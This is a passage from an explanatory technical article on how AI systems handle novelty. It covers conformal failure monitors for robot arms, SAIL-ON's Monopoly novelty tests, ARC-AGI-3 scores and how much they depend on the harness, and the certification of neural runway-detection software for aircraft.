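The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. For one particular set of 99, the true rate will usually be somewhere between 2% and 10%. The 5% is also an average over tasks. If 90% of runs are easy and have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the other 10% could have a rate of 41% and the average would still be 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every condition.

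The procedure also does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures, because it uses no failed runs. Detection depends on whether failing runs get higher scores than successful ones. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the threshold would still limit false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would catch only about 5% of failures.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false, as with alarms for unfamiliar frames on the road. An alarm therefore does not mean that the robot is failing with 95% probability, although *SAFE* describes a similar threshold as giving that "nominal confidence".

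Most importantly, the ranking argument assumes that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. Novelty breaks this assumption. If moving the lamp raises every score, a successful run may no longer have an equal chance of each rank and could exceed the threshold almost every time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior can also invalidate the guarantee.

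Xu and colleagues' results show both the method's value and this weakness. With α at 5%, the best scores had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. A figure of 76% could mean catching 57% of failures with false alarms on 5% of successful runs, or catching 80% with false alarms on 28%. The 76% figure is also somewhat optimistic, because it uses whichever score did best in each test.

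In simulation, alarm thresholds set using familiar runs still worked after the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm during the task. On real robots, they started one task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and another with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some monitors then flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms were justified, because the robot often succeeded slowly or with jerky movements.

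Recalibrating under the new conditions helped, but this takes 17 to 20 successful runs. With the crumpled towel, the robot succeeded 58% of the time, so collecting 17 successes would take about 29 attempts, during which the robot would have no reliable monitor. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead trains and calibrates its detector on deliberately altered scenes. Like outlier exposure, this helps mainly with changes that engineers anticipate.

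### Using the robot model's own features

*SAFE* argues that a monitor trained only on successful runs is too strict for a robot that is supposed to attempt new tasks, because it treats anything new as a failure. The paper's detector learns from both successful and failed runs. A small network reads the robot model's internal features at each step and produces a score, and it is trained to give failed runs higher scores.

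The researchers tested the detector on tasks left out of its training. They recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on a real arm for each of 13 tasks and held back three tasks at a time. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. The distance methods compare features with stored examples, as they do for image classifiers, but here they used examples of both success and failure.

| Detector | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, known tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
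|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |

SAFE did best on average, but on new tasks with the real arm it gave a successful run a higher failure score than a failed one in 36% of pairs. Its false-alarm rate also exceeded the chosen level in three of five sets of tests. The researchers had calibrated the threshold on known tasks and used it on new ones, so the conformal guarantee did not apply.

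In LIBERO, a run ends when the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A detector could therefore get a perfect score just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the same point in time.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no examples of failed runs. It raises an alarm only when the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of movement is also uncertain. A new tablecloth should therefore cause no alarm if the planned movements remain consistent. But if a robot confidently reaches for a memorised position, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the monitor might not raise an alarm.

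### After an alarm

*SAFE* lists stopping, going back and asking for help as possible responses for the robot. Stopping is often safer for an arm than for a car, because a motionless arm above a table is rarely in anyone's way. Stopping could still cause harm if the arm is pouring hot water or holding a needle in a patient's tissue. The Cruise taxi's pullover showed that a standard fallback can make matters worse, so engineers need to choose a fallback for each stage of a task. For example, an arm carrying a glass might lower it to the table before stopping.

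Some of FAIL-Detect's alarms came as the nut slipped from the gripper or the robot dropped a hammer, too late for any response to prevent the fall. *ActProbe* (2026) tries to predict failure from the robot's planned movements alone, and reports that its alarms come before a failure becomes visible.

Going back and trying again makes sense after a chance slip. It is less useful when the model is wrong about the scene, because the same policy will probably repeat the mistake. A robot could keep grasping indefinitely at the place where a bottle used to be, so it needs a limit on retries, after which it calls a person.

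The person called by the monitor can finish the task by steering the arm, and the recording then becomes a new demonstration. It starts from a state the robot reached through its own error, which is the kind of example DAgger collects. But false alarms also take up that person's time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, someone responsible for 20 robots that each make 200 successful runs a day would get 200 needless calls daily. In a new setting where the monitor flags nearly every run, that person would have to supervise almost all the work until engineers recalibrated the monitor.

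## Games whose rules change or are never stated

A robot arm that stops and calls a person responds safely but does not adapt. Researchers often study adaptation in games, where they can change a rule at an exact moment, measure the effect, and repeat the test thousands of times without hurting anyone.

In a Monopoly test from a US defence research programme, the software (the agent) can already play the game but gets no warning that something in it will change. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in 2026, the agent is given neither the rules nor the goal.

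### What counts as a novelty

The Monopoly test belongs to SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some teams built agents, and others invented the changes used to test them. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023), SAIL-ON counts any broken assumption as a novelty, whether explicit or implicit, including assumptions about other agents. The programme sorted novelties into eight levels and planned to work through them in three phases. The road examples below are only illustrations.

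| Phase | Level | Example on a road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objects | A kind of barrier the car has never encountered |
| 2 | Agents | Delivery robots start using the road |
| 2 | Actions | Drivers begin making U-turns at junctions |
| 2 | Relations | The bus lane moves to the other side of the car lane |
| 2 | Interactions | Drivers stop letting each other merge |
| 3 | Rules | The whole town switches to driving on the left |
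| 3 | Goals | Drivers who usually head home are looking for parking near a stadium |
| 3 | Events | A river floods the road |

At each level, the novelty can be a new class of thing, a changed attribute of a known thing, or a changed representation, such as a different arrangement of the board.

*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, defines novelty more simply, as any element that was absent from the agent's training environments. The two definitions can give different results. A car in an unusual shade of green is a new element but probably breaks no assumption, and a one-way street that reverses overnight breaks an assumption without adding any element. The programme's definition is more useful for safety because it concerns what the agent relies on. It also makes novelty relative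 to the agent, as *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* does, so the same event can be novel to one system and familiar to another.

### A Monopoly player that updates its model

In Monopoly, players move around a board by rolling dice, buy properties and charge each other rent. The last player who is not bankrupt wins. Each SAIL-ON trial consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluators introduced one change in one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. They did not tell the teams which changes were possible.

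*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that did best on most measures in what was then the latest evaluation. The agent uses model-based adaptation: it keeps an explicit model of the game, including rents, dice probabilities and the order of the board, and corrects the parts that change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents trained by trial and error would need retraining even after a change in rents, because their knowledge of rents is spread through a network's parameters.

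The agent looks only one step ahead. A single dice roll or an opponent's decision can ruin a longer plan, and the evaluators allowed at most three hours per game, too little to simulate many possible futures for every move. The agent therefore works out the position that would follow each move and calculates its value:

V = A + R_short + R_long + M

A is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. R_short is the rent the agent expects to collect minus the rent it expects to pay over the next five turns. R_long is the same difference over five trips around the board, assuming players are equally likely to land on any property. M is the potential value of completing a colour set, which lets the owner build on those properties and charge much more rent.

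The agent can replace the rents in the formula when they change. Suppose it owns a property with a rent of $100, and each of three opponents has a 20% chance of landing there. The expected income is $60. If the evaluators triple the rent, the same formula gives $180. M adapts similarly. The agent halves a set's potential value for every property it still lacks, so owning two of three is worth half the full potential. If the set grows to four properties, owning two is worth a quarter.

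The agent reads some of these numbers from the state of the game and infers others from experience. For dice, it combines the rolls it observes with a prior belief, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier rolls. If the prior is worth ten rolls of each face, and 20 of the next 40 real rolls are sixes, the estimated probability of a six is (10 + 20) / (60 + 40), or 30%. With a prior worth one roll of each face, the estimate is 21/46, or about 46%. With a weak prior, the agent adapts faster to a loaded die but also overreacts to a lucky streak.

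### Winning without noticing

The evaluators counted a change as detected only if the agent reported it correctly and had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial. To measure the agent's reaction, they divided its win rate after the change by the baseline player's win rate before it. The table gives the win rates themselves, as percentages, with the best rival team's figure for each row.

| Change | Detected | Best rival detected | Games won | Best rival won |
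|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| New classes, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| New classes, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| New classes, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Changed attributes, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Changed layout, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
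| Changed layout, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Changed layout, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent was best at detecting changed attributes, such as rents and mortgage rates, which its model already contained. It did worst with hard new classes, where its win rate fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected for each of four equally good players. The evaluators kept the changes secret, so the cause is uncertain. A likely cause is that the formula had no term for a new kind of property or action, and updating the existing numbers could not add one.

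Under hard layout changes, the agent detected only 32% of the changes but won 82% of its games. This is probably partly because it reads the current board from the game state, so its calculations can use the new layout even if its detector reports nothing. The detection measure is also strict. A detector that never misses a change but has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal game would score only 61% if the change came in game 50, because the probability of no earlier false alarm is 0.99⁴⁹.

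A change can also make winning easier. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts novelties by their effect on the best solution. A barrier novelty makes the shortest solution longer, for example by requiring two keys for a door that needed one. A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, and a delta novelty changes it but leaves its length the same. The Monopoly agent won 94% of its games after medium attribute changes, compared with its usual 76%, perhaps because those changes hurt its fixed-strategy opponents more.

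Gopalakrishnan and colleagues present the win rates as evidence that the agent adjusts well. But they do not report how it performs with the updating switched off, so readers cannot tell how much of the result came from adaptation and how much from good ordinary play. The detection figures may also be imprecise. If 32% means 8 trials out of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 54%. The win rates are more reliable because every trial contains many games.

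### Adapting more slowly than people

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) applies the SAIL-ON programme's hierarchy to Angry Birds, a game with simulated physics in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It introduces one novelty for each of the hierarchy's eight levels, including the rules, goals and events that SAIL-ON had left for its third phase, and combines each with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling objects. The old solution fails in all 40 combinations, so an agent cannot succeed by ignoring the change, as the Monopoly agent may have done.

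Gamage and colleagues tested 11 agents and found that people did far better than any of them. Some agents that played the normal game well did much worse after a change, and those that could adapt typically took longer than people. Detecting a change was trivial in this design, because an agent only had to notice that its usual shot failed, so the hard part was finding a new solution.

Some rule changes open a shortcut but leave the old solution working. If a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent in Balloch and colleagues' grid world may keep fetching the key indefinitely. Its success rate stays the same, and it will discover the quicker route only if it sometimes tries something else.

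These tests also do not measure whether an agent remembers the old rules. Balloch and colleagues point out that continual learning, in which a system learns a series of tasks, also tests it on all the earlier tasks, while novelty adaptation tests it only on the current world. An agent could therefore score well by overwriting what it knew. This would be a poor strategy for a self-driving car in a town where a street reverses direction only on market days, because the car would need the old rule again afterwards.

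### Games without instructions

The Monopoly agent could revise numbers in a model that people had written for it, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to build the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of 135 games created by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can act by pressing one of up to five keys, pressing an undo key or clicking a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nothing on the screen states the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement.

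Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player should have learned. The world changes only when the player acts, so there is no penalty for taking time to think. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person finishes all of them.

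The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a agent completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, with h no greater than a, its score for the level is:

S = (h / a)²

An agent that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an agent that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as people, scores 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. An agent can earn a little extra on a level by beating the human baseline, but this cannot make up for unfinished levels. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the formula penalises exploration quadratically but does not penalise internal computation, which favours agents that compute for a long time before each move.

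The choice of baseline affects the scores. The baseline was originally the second-best of the ten people, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April 2026 the foundation had changed it to roughly the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to match. The best AI score was still only 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

### Learning within the context

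Nobody retrains a large language model during one of these games. Its parameters stay fixed, and it learns from its context, the text it receives with each request. This is called in-context learning. Let θ be the parameters and c the context. The model chooses each action from a probability distribution that depends on both:

P(action | c, θ)

Playing a game changes only the context c, not the parameters θ that were set in training. Suppose the context records that a yellow key failed to open a door and a blue key succeeded. The network's attention mechanism compares the current situation with earlier text and draws information from the relevant parts, so the model can become more likely to pick up the blue key at the next door. A few-shot classifier also learns without retraining when it adds a new class centre, but a language model can record a rule, a failed experiment or a plan.

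According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without reasoning still do poorly on the first ARC puzzles, from 2019, even though the context includes a few worked examples of each hidden rule. The first large improvement came from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. A reasoning model adds its intermediate steps to the context, so it can test a guess about the rule and build on the result.

A model can also easily lose the context from earlier in a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol played badly. The foundation's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. In one public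 game, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level alone, so a model that took as many actions could lose its record of how the level began.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. With these changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so much of its apparent inability to learn came from losing earlier information.

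In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting, but what one copy of a model learns this way disappears with its context unless someone saves it, and other copies do not receive it. By contrast, Waymo's software updates changed every car at once, so any improvement or fault reached the whole fleet.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%, and to 99.9%

Scores on the foundation's standard harness rose quickly after March. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. These scores are from the foundation's unpublished games, which are harder than the public ones. OpenAI's 38.3% therefore does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

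ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for keeping reasoning and compacting the record. The table compares the two sets of results, in per cent, at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
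| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score on the standard harness but hardly affected it on the provider's. On the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with no reasoning effort than with a little. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the provider's harness than with maximum effort on the standard one.

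The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games of this kind if it keeps its earlier reasoning. At maximum effort on the provider's harness, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The harness does not seem to have supplied the answers. Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Results from benchmark-specific harnesses can be very misleading. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

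Only the 62.7% can be compared with earlier scores such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the 99.9% came from a different harness as well as a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt on "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but does not mention that the 96% behind this claim came from the provider's harness.

Neither figure shows how unfamiliar the games were to the model. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, and the foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether by design or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours although nobody had given it that code. The unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones but have the same format.

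A test on another set of games gives some reason for caution. The Decoder reports that on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with the model having been trained on similar games, though his test cannot establish how Anthropic trained it. The reported Witness results are for Opus 5, not Astra, so they do not show how far Astra's skill extends.

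Astra's records of its play show model-based adaptation without a model supplied by engineers. It kept compact notes of where objects were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. *Schema* (2026) similarly builds an agent around program induction, which means finding a program that reproduces a game's observed behaviour. An agent that can write new terms for its model might cope better with the new classes that the Monopoly agent could not handle, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test this directly, because its players know from the start that everything is new and do not have to notice, as the Monopoly agent did, that a familiar game has changed.

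### When a mistake cannot be replayed

ARC-AGI-3 penalizes some mistakes. One game gives the player three lives, and every wasted action lowers the score. But a player can often undo a move, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

The foundation argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, since an agent that takes fewer actions faces fewer hazards. This is true only if all actions are about equally dangerous. Suppose one agent solves a problem in 10 actions, each with a 1% chance of irreversible harm, and another takes 30 actions with a 0.1% chance each. The first has a 9.6% chance of causing harm and the second 3.0%. If the human baseline is 10 actions, the first agent scores 100% and the safer one 11%.

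Average win rates also hide the losses an agent takes while it learns. If a Monopoly agent loses the first five games after a rule change and then wins 80% of the next 45, its overall win rate is 72%, which looks like a minor setback. For a car or an aircraft, those five losses might be crashes. Tests for such systems should separately report what happened when the agent first encountered a change, and whether it could have recovered from the result.

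The Monopoly agent does contain one rule suited to irreversible losses. Before comparing the value of its moves, it rejects any that could leave it bankrupt, even if they would pay off on average. One of its two checks is:

cash + expected rent income + part of the mortgage value − cost of the move − highest possible rent > 0

Suppose the agent has $500, the move costs $200 and the highest rent it could owe is $250. If we leave out the other two terms, it would have $50 to spare, so the check allows the move. But if the evaluators have doubled that rent without the agent noticing, it could end up $200 short. An agent can win most of its games without detecting a change, but a safety margin based on old assumptions may fail the first time it is needed.

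A detector that works in a simulator can also raise constant alarms outside it. Doctor and colleagues describe planning software for an underwater vehicle that had, in effect, learned to treat every change in its sensor readings as a real change in the world. Readings vary all the time in the sea, so the vehicle could keep replanning until it froze or drifted off course. The engineers solved this by grouping similar readings, so that small variations no longer counted as discrepancies. A single wrong prediction at sea may only reflect sensor noise, but ARC-AGI-3 has no such noise, so a wrong prediction there proves that the agent's model is incomplete.

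*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that an agent describe a novelty before choosing a response. A car might describe only whether an object is moving and whether it is on the road. If the car cannot do that, it slows down by default or asks a person. In the paper's example, a passenger tells the car that a black patch ahead is tar. Asking works only if there is time and the person knows the answer. The approach also requires the agent to limit its experiments to actions it can undo, a skill that neither game measures.

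## Certifying aircraft software against situations nobody has listed

An aviation authority has to certify an aircraft system before it enters service, which means accepting evidence that the system is safe enough for its purpose. With ordinary software, engineers write detailed requirements and show which lines of code meet each one. They cannot do this for a neural network that finds runways in camera images, because none of its code describes a runway in haze. The network's behaviour comes from its training images, and the authority has to judge how it will handle situations those images do not show.

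The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked on this problem with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops software for autonomous flight. EASA called their first joint report, from 2020, a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for a process that produces such evidence for machine learning. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean applied the process to a landing system for small aircraft. Daedalean did this in a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but carried out most of the analysis itself.

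### What EASA asks for

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". Applicants should be able to say what the system is for and what it must not be used for, and show that their data represent the conditions in which it will be used. They also need a way to detect unexpected behaviour and changes in the data once the system is in use.

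The process from the Daedalean projects turns these demands into steps. Engineers define the operating conditions, measure how well their data cover them, and design a detector for input that falls outside those conditions. They train the network, test it on images the developers have not used, and test it again on the aircraft's computer, since converting the network to run there can change its behaviour. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If its images differ considerably from the developers' images, the requirements were probably ambiguous.

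Daedalean's system uses a single camera. One network finds the runway in the picture, and another describes the runway's outline with six numbers. Ordinary software combines these with the runway's width, which it looks up in a database, to calculate the aircraft's position. The operational design domain includes these limits:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (0.6 to 3.7 km) |
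| Angle of approach above the horizontal | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centre line | Up to 5° |
| Height of the sun | More than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 4 km |
| Runway | Hard surface, clear markings, listed in the database |

The aircraft can check the sun's height with a clock and its rough position. Only the image can show whether snow hides the markings, so the system depends on its detector for that condition.

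During test flights in Florida in March 2021, the network's written operating limits did not match the conditions in which it actually worked. The system gave useful guidance after sunset, outside those limits, when the runway was barely visible. In daytime, at a runway absent from its training data, it worked on two approaches but gave no guidance on two others because a parallel runway came into view first.

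On another approach, the system underestimated its distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. If the database lists a 30-metre runway as 27 metres wide, every calculated distance comes out 10% too short. A detector of unfamiliar images cannot catch this error, because the image itself is normal.

### Evidence that the data cover the domain

Six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. If engineers divide the range of each into ten intervals, there are a million combinations, so a million images would average one per combination. Adding ten heights of the sun and four seasons would make 40 million combinations. Engineers therefore have to assume that the network behaves similarly between the combinations they have tested.

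Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images, at six a second, would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take 20 people about six weeks. The network produces an uncertainty estimate for each of its six outputs, and they measure its errors in units of that uncertainty. They calculate that, in a test on a million images, the true average error would lie within about 0.03 units of the measured one, with a one-in-ten-million chance that this is wrong for any of the six outputs.

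The calculation treats every image as an independent draw, which makes the margin far too narrow. At 70 knots, an aircraft covers the system's operating range in about 87 seconds, so 46 hours would contain about 1,900 approaches, each with about 500 very similar images. If each approach counted as one observation, the margin would be 23 times wider, or about 0.66.

Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of this calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. They disclose the omission, and the calculation is only an illustration. But evidence of coverage should reveal any runway that meets all the written conditions and still produces biased errors, and an average that excludes one such runway cannot show how the network would perform on the next.

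### Detecting input outside the domain

Daedalean's detector was unfinished on the day of the test flights, so it was switched off. While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river as a runway because two bridges across the river looked like the ends of a runway.

Daedalean later tested a detector on a collection of such false runways. The reported figures make sense only if "recall" means the share of familiar images that the detector accepts. On that reading, the detector accepted 96.4% of familiar images at the chosen threshold, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were familiar. The second figure depends on the mix of images in the test, so it does not show what share of the false runways the detector accepted. The company also used these images to choose the threshold, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

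Judging by the published examples, the familiar images that the detector wrongly rejected showed runways that were very near, very far away or hard to see. At six images a second, rejecting 3.6% of them means about one rejection every five seconds. Software that smooths the position over time could fill isolated gaps, but rejections that cluster at the edge of the domain would interrupt the guidance.

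### The rules in 2025 and 2026

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. Daedalean's system would be at level 1 if it only showed guidance to a pilot, who could ignore it and land by eye. If it were connected to an autopilot, it would be at level 2 or 3.

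EASA published guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024, but its detailed rules were still proposals in September 2026. In November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. The September paper's list of EASA's recent work does not include one.

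In June 2026, the agency also published draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time, including flights where the responsible person is elsewhere or absent. It took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Work on the harder question of how to certify a system that nobody is watching is therefore at the earliest stage.

### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, deals with systems that work as designed but whose design or abilities are inadequate for the situation. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description, since the log recorded no sensor fault. The standard sorts scenarios in two ways, as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. Here is how the landing system's experience might fit:

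| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clearly marked runway in daylight | A parallel runway that comes into view first |
| Unknown | An unusual building that does not affect the system | A river with two bridges, before the test flight |

Engineers aim to make the set of unknown, hazardous scenarios acceptably small. They try to make hazardous scenarios safe by changing the design or restricting its use, and to identify unknown ones through testing and analysis. The river became a known hazard once the system had tracked it. If Daedalean showed that its detector reliably rejected such rivers, they would become known and safe.

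Nobody can directly measure the risk from unknown hazards, because any hazard they could list would already be known. Engineers can instead estimate how often the system fails for any reason and how often it encounters something new.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of each other. The probability of having none in n hours is exp(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ that makes this probability 5%:

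λ = −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The same reasoning applies to showing that a detector misses at most 1% of patients with a disease, which requires testing it on 299 such patients without a miss. If there were no failures in Daedalean's 46 hours of images, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 15 hours. For airliners, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, though targets for light aircraft are lower. Proving by testing that a system meets the airliner target takes about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

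A system that just meets the target, failing on average once in a billion hours, has only a 5% chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

The bound also assumes that the software stays the same, that someone notices every failure, and that future flights resemble the test flights. An update breaks the first assumption. Strictly, the count should then restart, because a new release can introduce a new fault, as one did in Waymo's cars. The last assumption fails when conditions change, as it does for the conformal thresholds of robot arms. For example, hours flown in clear weather provide little evidence about flights in haze.

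Aircraft makers do not rely on testing alone to reach such targets. They can also combine independent systems. If two systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and only a failure of both in the same hour is catastrophic, a catastrophic failure occurs about once in a billion hours. Each system then needs only about 95,000 hours of testing. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a camera can provide guidance when satellite navigation fails, so the two might make a good pair, but they could fail together if both took the runway's details from the same faulty database. If a shared fault occurred once in a million hours, the pair would fail at least that often, however reliable each system was otherwise.

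### How often the next surprise is new

Suppose an airline records 10,000 surprises, events that its software did not expect, and sorts them into types. If 200 types appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new type is:

P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

N₁ is the number of types seen once, and N is the total number of surprises. The formula works because if we removed one record at random and treated it as the next surprise, it would look new only if no other record had its type. This is true of 200 of the 10,000 records.

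The estimate assumes that surprises are independent draws from a distribution that does not change, that crews report all of them, and that someone sorts them consistently. Each assumption could easily fail. If one storm surprises five aircraft, its type appears five times and no longer counts towards N₁, so the estimate is too low. A new airport or a new kind of drone changes the distribution. Two analysts may also disagree about whether the river is a new type of surprise if one files it under "false runway" and the other uses "bridges" as a type.

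The 2% also does not measure how many types are missing or how dangerous they are. It could represent 200 unseen types that each make up 0.01% of surprises, or 20,000 that each make up 0.0001%. In the second case, engineers could study hundreds of new types and hardly reduce the chance of encountering another.

If the aircraft encounter a surprise every 100 hours on average, the estimate implies a new type about every 5,000 hours. To keep catastrophes caused by new types below the target rate of one per billion hours, no more than one new type in 200,000 could be catastrophic. The 10,000 records cannot establish that, so the system needs a safe response to surprises that engineers have not yet studied.

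### Where a detector fits in a safety argument

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review what detectors can contribute to a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They report that before the system runs, engineers can use detectors to find gaps in the training data or areas where the network has learned poorly, and can make a detector's error rates one of the conditions for release. Once the system is in use, an alarm can start a fallback, call a person or prompt retraining, after which the safety case also needs updating.

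Their most useful distinction is between three reasons a network might fail on a traffic sign. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough data. Only the Chinese sign is outside the car's written limits, so a detector built to enforce those limits could miss the other two failures. The runway that Balduzzi and colleagues left out seems similar to the rare sign.

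Hodge and colleagues also warn that unfamiliar input is not always unsafe. The robot arms' monitors, for example, flagged successful runs. Hodge and colleagues object to studies that present a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99% of the time may still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%.

Suppose the landing system locks on to a false runway once every 10 hours and the detector misses 5% of these errors. The aircraft would then get false guidance once every 200 hours, which is 20 times better but still far from once in a billion hours. Other safeguards, such as a pilot or an independent sensor, would have to provide the rest of the reduction. According to Hodge and colleagues, most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the network and not the whole system, so there is little evidence that these safeguards would be enough. Few papers report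 how long their detectors take to run, and fewer give the longest possible time, which a safety case for an aircraft would need.

### A simple controller in reserve

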